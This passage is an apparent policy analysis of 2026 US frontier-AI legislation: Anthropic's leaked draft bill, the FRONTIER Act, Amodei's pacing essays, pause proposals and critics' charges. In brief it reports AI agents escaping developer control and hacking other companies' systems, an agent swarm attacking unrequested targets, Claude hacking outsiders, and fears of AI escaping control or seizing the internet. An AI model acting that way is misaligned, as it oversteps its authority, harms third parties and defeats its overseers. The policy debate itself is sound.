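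### The damage thresholds

The 陈 analysis noted that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have reached the draft's thresholds. Officials could in principle still act before anyone died, because the thresholds apply to the harm a model is about to cause. But the lack of a qualifying incident suggests that the case would be hard to prove. Even if a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, officials would still have to persuade a judge that 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, might soon follow.

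Cimino answered that the thresholds came directly from California law. SB 53 does contain them, but it uses them to decide which dangers a company must plan for and disclose. It does not require anyone to prove that a disaster of that size is imminent before the company must act. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", and Mowshowitz agreed that they had always been a compromise. Mowshowitz thought the attack on Hugging Face had changed the politics by giving advocates a real example to point to, whereas previously opponents could invent far-fetched ones.

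### What the states would lose

Calvin also argued that getting a court order to block or restrict a frontier model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law. The draft would create a blocking power that no federal statute on frontier safety now provides, but it would also take away other powers, and his argument depends on their removal.

Losing the three state laws on frontier safety would do little to reduce states' power to block a dangerous model. New York removed the ban on dangerous releases from the RAISE Act, and SB 53 provides only for fines. But states also have older and broader laws, such as those California used to sue OpenAI a month after the leak. If a state used one to ask a court to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, the draft's restriction on state courts might defeat the request. A legislature that wanted to restore New York's ban on dangerous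 releases would face the same obstacle.

The FRONTIER Act would leave states more room to regulate. It would override their rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, and preserve general laws that do not target AI developers. It does not list bans on dangerous releases among the subjects it would override. A company could still argue that a particular ban amounted to an audit rule, especially if the ban required an outside body's approval before release.

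Cimino said that the draft's language on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. The company wanted states to keep an important role, including in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He pointed out that the draft already preserved whistleblower laws and state common-law liability and resolved ambiguities in favour of the states. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limits on regulation. Mowshowitz welcomed the promised revision but still found the position unacceptable, because the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had always set as its condition for overriding state law.

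### A serious danger that is not imminent

Suppose a very large developer has released a model, and its outside evaluator concludes that the safeguards against biological misuse are weak. A small group would still need about two years of laboratory work to turn the model's advice into a weapon. The evaluator estimates a 3% chance of a mass-casualty attack in that time, but the developer estimates 0.1% and refuses to change anything.

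Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not stop the model because the danger, though serious, is hard to call imminent when the attack is two years away. For the same reason, the evaluator would have no duty to warn Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce could not write a rule demanding better safeguards, and a state could not suspend the model. The developer would still face lawsuits if an attack happened. The public would therefore be relying on later liability to influence a company that thinks the danger is tiny, as it would have been under the approach in Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047.

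The FRONTIER Act would put more pressure on the developer. The evaluator would send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, with a list of recommended fixes. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The evaluator would then have a week to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send Commerce the main findings and the evaluator's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. Missing these steps could cost it up to $1 million a day.

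The bill does not directly require the developer to adopt the fixes, but Commerce must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. It could also raise the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and a developer that then broke its own framework could have to pay up to $1 million a day. The result would depend on how strict officials were.

The Secretary might also try an emergency order. The US House of Representatives text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Government lawyers could argue that a 3% risk exists now, even though the attack would come later. The developer would answer that this reading makes every catastrophic risk imminent, so the word "imminent" would add nothing. The developer's reading seems better, but the Secretary might still win because a court could overturn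 the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide the question without giving special weight to the Secretary's view.

Anthropic's framework deals with this case most directly. The evaluator has found a significant risk despite the safeguards, and the developer's disagreement does not cancel that finding. The agency could seek a fine or stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. Lawmakers would have to choose that option from those in the framework, and someone would have to decide whether 3% was "significant", which it surely is for a risk of mass casualties.

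In this case, the draft is weaker than the framework it was supposed to translate into legislation. The imminence test weakens it more than the judge's role does, because even a quick and sympathetic court could not block the model under that test. Cimino said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, but that does not explain why the company left out this part. Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it, so Anthropic seemed roughly satisfied with a compromise he would reject.

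### A company with reason to fear the government

The government had already restricted Anthropic's models without a clear procedure. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that the company needed a special licence to distribute its Mythos and Fable 5 models anywhere in the world or share them with people who were not US citizens. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* described how Anthropic then had to take down a product used by millions of people because of concerns officials had not publicly explained.

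Anthropic had little warning. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that the administration's written policy and its officials' statements had suggested Anthropic was free to release Fable. Some of the company's usual opponents also objected. Neil Chilson, who had attacked the Center for AI Policy's licensing plan in 2024, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make every company slower to release new models. R Street's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes them as calling the episode "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem", whatever one thought of Anthropic's lobbying.

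Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. The administration had sought to designate it a supply-chain risk because the company refused to change its contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Meanwhile, other officials were trying to give more government agencies access to Mythos. Anthropic could reasonably suspect that officials would use a safety power for other purposes. The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, whose office had sent the June letter. A comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* argued more generally that executive power of this kind invites abuse under any administration.

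Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and now focused on protecting itself. Mowshowitz took seriously the danger that officials would abuse the power, especially by merely threatening an order, but still thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first. He thought the company worried more about rules the government might enforce against it than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

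Fear of a hostile administration is a good reason to involve an independent judge early. It is also some reason to be wary of licensing, since officials could deny a licence to an evaluator they disliked. But it does not explain why the draft would stop state courts from suspending a model. Those courts do not answer to the President, so a company worried about federal abuse might even prefer them.

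The draft might not have protected Anthropic from what happened in June, either. It would have barred other agencies from suspending models, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls, which Lutnick had used, or the government's other national security powers. The FRONTIER Act contains a stronger protection, because any federal action that limits a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk must follow the act's procedure, and a developer can sue if it does not. But that clause applies only when the government acts on that ground, so a company might struggle to show that it applied if officials restricted its model without explanation.

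## Slowing down or stopping: the dispute over pace

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and its critics argued about how fast the whole industry should move, as well as about letting officials block individual dangerous models. They were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that by November, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

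### What people mean by a pause

In a unilateral pause, one company stops without waiting for its rivals. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants Anthropic to do this, as does Zvi Mowshowitz. Supporters call the strategy SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

A national slowdown set by law would bind every frontier developer in the United States but let them all keep working. Dario Amodei holds this position.

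A verified international pause would bind China as well as the United States, with some way to check that both complied. The AI Futures Project wants an international agreement to slow down, and thinks the United States should stop first to help get one. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes campaigning mainly for SURA, but also prefers a mutual pause that includes governments. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander gives his second choice as a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

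A ban on superintelligence would forbid companies from building AI that surpasses people in general, no matter how slowly they worked toward it. The campaign group ControlAI and the sponsors of the Ban Superintelligence Act want such a ban. More than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters in November asked for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

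### Amodei's case for going slower

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believed that spending "even an extra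 year or two" on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and training methods, as bank regulators sometimes do by placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei warned that some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its export controls on China.

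Others had already asked for something similar. A letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the labs to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. It added that the framework should not replace government action.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that the industry should not police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead benefits if its competitors have to hold their positions, which is a reason to have a government set the pace. Amodei's next essay gave government a much larger role.

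### Five elements for a federal law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) appeared on 30 November, five weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress. It proposed five elements for a law on frontier AI:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models.
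3. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

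The blocking power Amodei proposed in his essay was much stronger than the one in Anthropic's draft bill, which had leaked six weeks earlier and required an imminent catastrophe and a federal judge's order. His proposal would let the government block training, internal use and public releases that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", through an administrative process designed to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Under this standard, officials could act in the earlier example, where an evaluator saw a 3% chance of a biological attack within two years. But the proposal could be weakened when it is written into a bill, as Anthropic's draft was weaker than the framework behind it.

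Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor, because the situation was urgent, and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He wanted to keep existing liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, and said that complying with the federal law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. Amodei's position falls short of strict liability.

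### How the waiting period would work

The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which each model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Companies already use AI for smaller research tasks, such as writing code to filter training data, so banning all use of AI in research would forbid a lot of ordinary work.

Suppose a company finishes training a much stronger model on 1 March. Its researchers could not use the model to improve future models until 30 April under a 60-day wait, or until 30 May under a 90-day wait. During the wait, they could study the new model and keep designing its successor with older models. An agency would have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

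Anthropic adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day version that still lets its staff use a new model for safety and security research. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining for its next models was moved from November to January or later, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

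The delay is not a pause of the kind that campaigners want, because research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would buy. Its model gives these median delays, with high uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
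|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures assume that companies apply the wait to every small improvement, an assumption the project calls generous. In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the project thinks that is a slight underestimate. Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still postpone dangerous capabilities very little.

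Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a rougher calculation. If AI escaped human control after six more generations of models, and nobody made any progress during the waits, six waits of 14 days would delay the escape by 84 days. The same arithmetic gives a delay of 12 to 18 months if each wait lasts 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's estimates are much lower, partly because they assume research continues during the wait, though the two calculations also measure the delay to different events.

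### Why the AI Futures Project would stop first

The project welcomed most of Amodei's plan. It fully supported risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and liked the waiting period but wanted a longer one. It also agreed that the government should be able to block models. Officials would have to make disputed judgements with immature methods, but the project thought this was still better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

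The project disagreed with Amodei about the fifth element. Blocking a model at a capability threshold requires someone to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, so the project would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research and development. Inspectors can measure computing power without settling how dangerous a model is. A cap also slows a company before it reaches a threshold, but it becomes less effective as better methods let researchers get more from the same machines.

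The larger disagreement is over how long a slowdown would need to last. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", and the project read him as implying that a slowdown in the United States alone would probably achieve this. The project thinks many years are necessary, because it believes researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. It reached this view after allowing for companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the project concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement.

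It would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

This plan could use up much of the American lead. If the United States were nine months ahead and talks failed after six, it would resume with a lead of perhaps three months and have less time for safety work than before. China would also have received part of what it wanted before conceding anything. But Chinese leaders have little reason to believe an American offer to slow down while American companies are speeding up, and a pause is easy to reverse. The gamble makes sense for people who think nine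 months of extra safety work would not be nearly enough anyway.

Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A verified global pause would remove the first objection but not the other two.

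### Whether one company should stop alone

Häggström compared Anthropic to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wrote that Amodei proposes to drive a little slower when he ought to stop. He complained that Amodei would not adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless competitors did too, and argued that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do.

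Alexander worries that if the most careful companies stop, less careful ones will overtake them. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, described the alternative, "plan C", as a race by the good companies to build dangerous AI first and then use their lead to make it safe. He considered this almost the same in practice as an openly nationalist race. Alexander replied that his first and second preferences were mutual pauses, so Buterin's description fits only what Alexander might accept if those failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sided with Buterin but thought the practical differences were smaller than they looked.

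Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed a unilateral pause that answers part of Alexander's worry. A company would stop its largest training runs or all its capabilities research, using its own definition of either. It would move the staff to alignment and product work and resume training if no rival followed, so its losses would last only as long as the trial. Irving also argued that a promise to pause if others do is not necessarily easier to obtain, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

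A company that paused for three months as a trial could still lose its whole lead, going by Amodei's estimate of the gap between American companies. Whether that matters depends on how much good a leading company does by its example and how much safer it is than the company that would replace it.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also said it used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, had weakened its safety pledges, and had "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

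Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Max Tegmark, Geoffrey Irving and the leaders of ControlAI and PauseAI signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything", so the text does not call for a pause, a ban or any particular law.

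The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) seems to have organised the coalition's statement, although CAIS's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes it as having "joined" the coalition. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, and Nolan both reported that CAIS had organised the statement, and the statement's contact addresses belong to CAIS. Jaan Tallinn backed both CAIS and Anthropic.

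CAIS made more specific accusations. It said that Anthropic had presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, lobbied to weaken safety bills, and in February dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Those commitments are the most relevant to pace, because they were a conditional form of what Häggström and Irving now want. Anthropic's lobbying record is more mixed, since it sought weaker enforcement in SB 1047 but later supported Illinois's audits.

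Amodei's second essay, twelve days later, answered some of the criticism. He denied that racing to the top, his term for leading the industry by example, means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field, and said that Anthropic had made many mistakes but that its record supported the strategy. Nolan described the waiting period as an attempt to address some of the critics' concerns. The waiting period does address the charge about self-improvement, but a 14-day experiment that the company can end at any time is a weak substitute for a commitment to stop.

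### Alignment, China and verification

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both fear losing control of AI, and neither wants China to win a race. Their proposals differ largely because they make different predictions.

Amodei and the project disagree most about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and that a year or two of extra work would help greatly. The project expects to need many years. Part of this gap comes from different targets, since cutting a 20% risk of catastrophe to 5% would reduce it greatly but not make it very small. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much alignment work remains, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer rules that officials can tighten.

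They disagree less about the size of the American lead. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and the project also thinks the lead is far too short for what it wants. Amodei's own figures are hard to reconcile, because a country that slows down alone can give up at most its lead, and six to twelve months is less than the "year or two" he hoped to gain. He needs the lead to grow or China to slow down as well. He supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ways to restrain China, so his domestic slowdown depends partly on how well such restraints work.

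Promises about pace are easier to verify inside one country. Embedded evaluators could check whether an American company had used a new model too early, and Amodei called them the key step in verifying any such promise. China would have to admit inspectors or accept some other form of monitoring. A huge training run is hard to hide because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but a small team that finds a better training method leaves few signs. An agreement to limit the largest training runs would therefore be easier to check than one to stop all research. Amodei stressed how hard it is to verify that authoritarian governments are complying, while the project would try for a deal and keep a fallback in case it failed.

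### From predictions to laws

Suppose four legislators all want to make an AI catastrophe very unlikely and to keep China from building superintelligence first. All four believe the United States is nine months ahead.

| Extra time the legislator thinks alignment needs | Could an agreement with China be verified? | Law the legislator would support |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Does not matter | A national slowdown, with three months of the lead to spare |
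| 5 years | Yes | An international slowdown, perhaps after a national pause |
| 5 years | No | A national slowdown that uses most of the lead, with tighter export controls |
| Nobody can say | Yes | An international ban on superintelligence until developers can show it is safe |

A legislator who expects alignment research to need five years and can't verify an agreement has no good option, because nine months would leave the research 51 months short. The table omits a unilateral pause by one company because it needs no law. Supporters of such a pause can also favour any of these laws. Mowshowitz, for example, backs a federal floor.

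All four legislators could vote for Amodei's first three elements, since every plan in the table depends on knowing what is happening inside the companies. They could also vote for his waiting period, though for different reasons. The legislator who expects alignment to take six months might consider 90 days enough, while the two who expect five years would want the agency to use its power to extend the wait. Congress could pass the law without agreeing on how long alignment will take, but it would leave that question to whoever ran the agency.

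## Whether asking for less is strategy or self-interest

The five elements that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 went well beyond what Anthropic had sought from California in 2024, or from Congress in the draft that leaked in October. Critics asked why the company had wanted so much less before. Amodei publicly answered twice that Anthropic had always pushed for the strongest law it thought could pass. In October, he was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had listed nine things the company had done in the past year that he found hard to reconcile with its warnings. In December, he was replying to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had written that it was time to judge Anthropic by its actions.

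### Amodei's defence

The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) published a full translation of Amodei's reply to Bullock in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*. The reply begins with SB 1047. Amodei wrote that social media posts made the bill look very likely to pass, but he soon concluded that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company became neutral or supportive. Anthropic had about 500 staff and did not count as large. According to Amodei, all the large companies hated the bill, far more than they dislike most legislation.

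Amodei spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks. He read the text repeatedly, asked other companies what worried them, read informed sceptics such as Dean Ball, and studied how laws had worked in other industries. He sketched several alternative structures for the bill and wrote most of Anthropic's July letter. Anthropic also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, and Amodei thinks it almost succeeded. But those companies found even the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic did not think a bill with further concessions would be worth supporting. Besides sending his cautious letter in August, Amodei phoned Newsom to repeat the company's position.

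Across the two replies, his defence of the softer positions rests on five premises:

1. SB 1047 could not become law unless a large AI company dropped its opposition.
2. A compromise had a better chance.
3. A modest law leads to stronger ones.
4. Advocates who asked for too much helped to create a lasting coalition against regulation.
5. A company has more influence on rivals and lawmakers if it leads the market.

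Someone who accepts all five should want Anthropic to stay at the frontier, support bills that can pass, and push for stronger regulation when the politics allow.

### Whether SB 1047 could have passed

Amodei had better information than most advocates about what other companies would accept, because he was talking to them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill to the end, and Newsom vetoed it.

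But Amodei's account leaves out xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, supported the bill. Amodei may not have counted xAI as a large company in 2024, or may have thought Musk's support carried little weight with a Democratic governor. If xAI counts, the bill met his condition but still failed.

Later bills fit the first premise fairly well. Amodei says legislators weakened SB 53 until at least one large company besides Anthropic was neutral, and Newsom signed it. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on condition that legislators weaken it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. But these laws were also milder than SB 1047 in most respects, so it is hard to tell whether the governors were responding to the companies' positions or to the bills' contents.

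Nobody can know what Newsom would have done with a different bill or a different letter from Anthropic. His stated objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, which Anthropic's main amendments did not address. But Anthropic's own position could also affect the outcome Amodei was trying to predict. A company that supports a bill only cautiously because it expects the bill to fail may make failure slightly more likely. With the large companies opposed, an enthusiastic letter from a small one would probably not have saved SB 1047, but the evidence does not make that certain, so Amodei's view that the original bill never had any chance is too confident.

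The events of 2024 offer little support for the second premise, since legislators granted eleven of Anthropic's fifteen requests at least in part and Newsom still vetoed the compromise. SB 53 is better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which was one of the inputs to that bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the full text of his October reply to Calvin, in which he says "we were not the limiting factor in the strength of the bill". His account is consistent with Anthropic's public request for more detail about tests and safeguards, though the company did not ask legislators to restore the audits they had removed.

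### Whether a modest law leads to a stronger one

Amodei wrote that SB 53's passage allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in five other states, and that the company had called the law only a start at the time. The laws did get stronger in one respect within a year, when Illinois added an outside audit. The Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months would go further, and The Information reported that it could set a new standard for AI regulation.

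New York is the best counterexample. Its legislature had already passed a stricter bill when Newsom signed SB 53. Hochul might have weakened that bill even without California's law, but she used the law as her model for doing so.

The third premise supports SB 53 much better than it supports the leaked draft, because a modest state law leaves other legislatures free to do more, while a modest federal law that overrides state laws does not. Hashim argued that the window for AI legislation was wide open in October and that Anthropic's bill "could slam it shut". Members of Congress who had just passed an AI safety law could tell voters that they had dealt with the problem, and companies that had adapted to the law would have a reason to defend it. Anthropic could have replied that Congress might pass something worse, as House Republicans had tried to do with their moratorium.

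### A strong bill against a compromise

Invented numbers help show how much depends on the risk of blocking later reform. In this example, a strong bill would bring 100 units of public benefit and has a 5% chance of passing, while a compromise would bring 30 units and has a 60% chance.

Strong bill: 5% × 100 = 5

Compromise: 60% × 30 = 18

The compromise is ahead by 13. But if asking for it makes later reform less likely, and the expected loss from that is more than 13, the strong bill is the better choice.

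That loss occurs only if the compromise passes, so it has to be about 22 units in those cases to average 13 overall. In this hypothetical, a later reform would add another 100 units and would have a 40% chance of passing if the compromise had never passed.

| Chance of later reform once the compromise passes | Expected gain or loss | Value of the compromise, against 5 for the strong bill |
|---|---|---|
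| 50% | 60% × 10 = 6 gained | 24 |
| 40% | None | 18 |
| 20% | 60% × 20 = 12 lost | 6 |
| 15% | 60% × 25 = 15 lost | 3 |

The compromise is still slightly better if it halves the chance of later reform, but worse if it cuts the chance to 15%. The top row is what Amodei says happened after SB 53, and the bottom row is what Hashim feared from the leaked draft. Both could be right, because SB 53 is a state law that other states can exceed, while the leaked draft would have displaced state laws on the same subjects.

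Advocates may also disagree about how much the compromise is worth. One who thinks only the power to block dangerous models would prevent a catastrophe might value a disclosure law at 5 instead of 30. Its expected value would then be 3, less than the strong bill's, even if passing it had no effect on later reform.

The 5% chance also depends on what the companies support. If a leading company's full support raised the strong bill's chance of passing to 20%, the bill would be worth 20 and would beat the compromise. Anthropic's support could hardly have done that in 2024, but by late 2026 it might have made a real difference. Feasibility is therefore a weaker excuse for the leaked draft than for the letter on SB 1047.

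Advocates can also ask for the strong bill first and settle for the compromise later. Mowshowitz thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered Congress the leaked draft as a "template or anchor", since others could bargain down from it. Amodei could reply from his experience with SB 1047 that an opening demand can be so high that opponents keep fighting after the advocates have come down. The large companies had organised against the original text, and the August amendments did not win them over.

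### Who created the coalition against regulation

Amodei goes further, saying that safety advocates unintentionally strengthened their opponents for years. His impression is that by promoting a bill that was too strong and turning it into a factional fight on social media, they helped create the polarised coalition against regulation that shaped AI policy in 2025 and 2026. He says Anthropic spent much of those two years on the defensive. It opposed several attempts to override state laws and funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against strict AI rules.

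Some of the record supports him. The emergency powers and long prison sentences in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft gave critics such as Neil Chilson plenty to quote. Modest proposals also won over some opponents of SB 1047, including Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the working group behind SB 53.

However, much of the industry fought modest bills too. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz advertised against RAISE, and the 2025 moratorium would have blocked even simple disclosure rules. People who want no state regulation at all had reason to fight such bills even without SB 1047. Amodei also says that during the fight over SB 1047, an investor made extreme, Mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. An investor willing to do that would probably not have stayed neutral on a somewhat weaker bill.

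Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, examined a later wave of hostility that followed a widely publicised resignation in September 2026. Accounts on X accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and Johnston found that industry insiders and political groups did much of the work of promoting this accusation. He acknowledged that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too. His evidence concerns who spread the backlash in 2026, not who started the coalition two years earlier, but it does show that the coalition had money and commercial motives of its own. Advocates may have made it easier for the coalition to recruit in 2024, but that is a much less serious charge than having created the opposition.

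### Whether influence depends on leading the market

In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei put more weight on the "race to the top", his theory that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He wrote that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Competitors have little reason to copy a company whose models nobody buys, and legislators can dismiss such a company's claim that a safety rule is practical.

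Even some critics accept part of this, and their agreement is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own claims. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but gives six arguments in its favour. Two of them concern influence: commercial success is extremely useful for shaping policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

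The history of the bills suggests that market leadership brings attention but much less agreement. In 2024, when Anthropic was small by Amodei's own account, it still persuaded California's legislators to rewrite much of SB 1047, though it could not persuade Google or the governor. By September 2026 it was one of the leading companies, and the heads of several rivals endorsed Amodei's essay on pace within hours. But his November proposals for a law met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

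The theory is also convenient for Anthropic, because it gives a safety reason for almost anything that makes the company bigger, including new chips, larger data centres and faster models. Each of those adds to the pressure on competitors to speed up. Testing the theory requires knowing how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling slightly behind. CA23 argues that the company will probably end up less than a month ahead of its rivals. If the lead can change hands that easily, a company in second place should lose little influence, and it could slow down without losing its say in Washington.

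### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Four of Calvin's nine examples were about building AI faster, and the rest concerned Anthropic's commitments and what it told the public and Congress. Mowshowitz reproduced the list and summarised Amodei's answer to each part.

| What Anthropic did, according to Calvin | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Set up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business that began before his call to slow down |
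| Signed deals for $500 billion of computing power | Same |
| Let Claude "lead" 26% of AI development tasks | Same |
| Spent huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | Same |
| Dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop | The company needed flexibility |
| Wrote a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use of its models | Same |
| Told Congress that a misconfiguration explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, then walked this back | Anthropic could have handled it better |
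| Remarked that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House announced accords on AI | Same |
| Circulated the draft federal bill | Same |

Amodei then gave his own list, which he argued far outweighed Calvin's. Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. It had put strong biological safeguards on its models after worrying results in trials that tested whether they could help someone make a weapon. It had delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, supported export controls, and clashed with the Pentagon. It had also published long safety reports, called for stricter laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

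Mowshowitz agreed that these actions had cost Anthropic a lot and did not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". He thought other legitimate considerations had left the company little choice in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

Many of the items on each side fit either explanation, so counting them settles little. A company would build chips and buy computing power whether it wanted only profit or believed it had to lead the market to make AI safer. Export controls may reduce the danger from China, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Commercial motive does not fully explain support for the controls, however, since Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had stopped supporting them.

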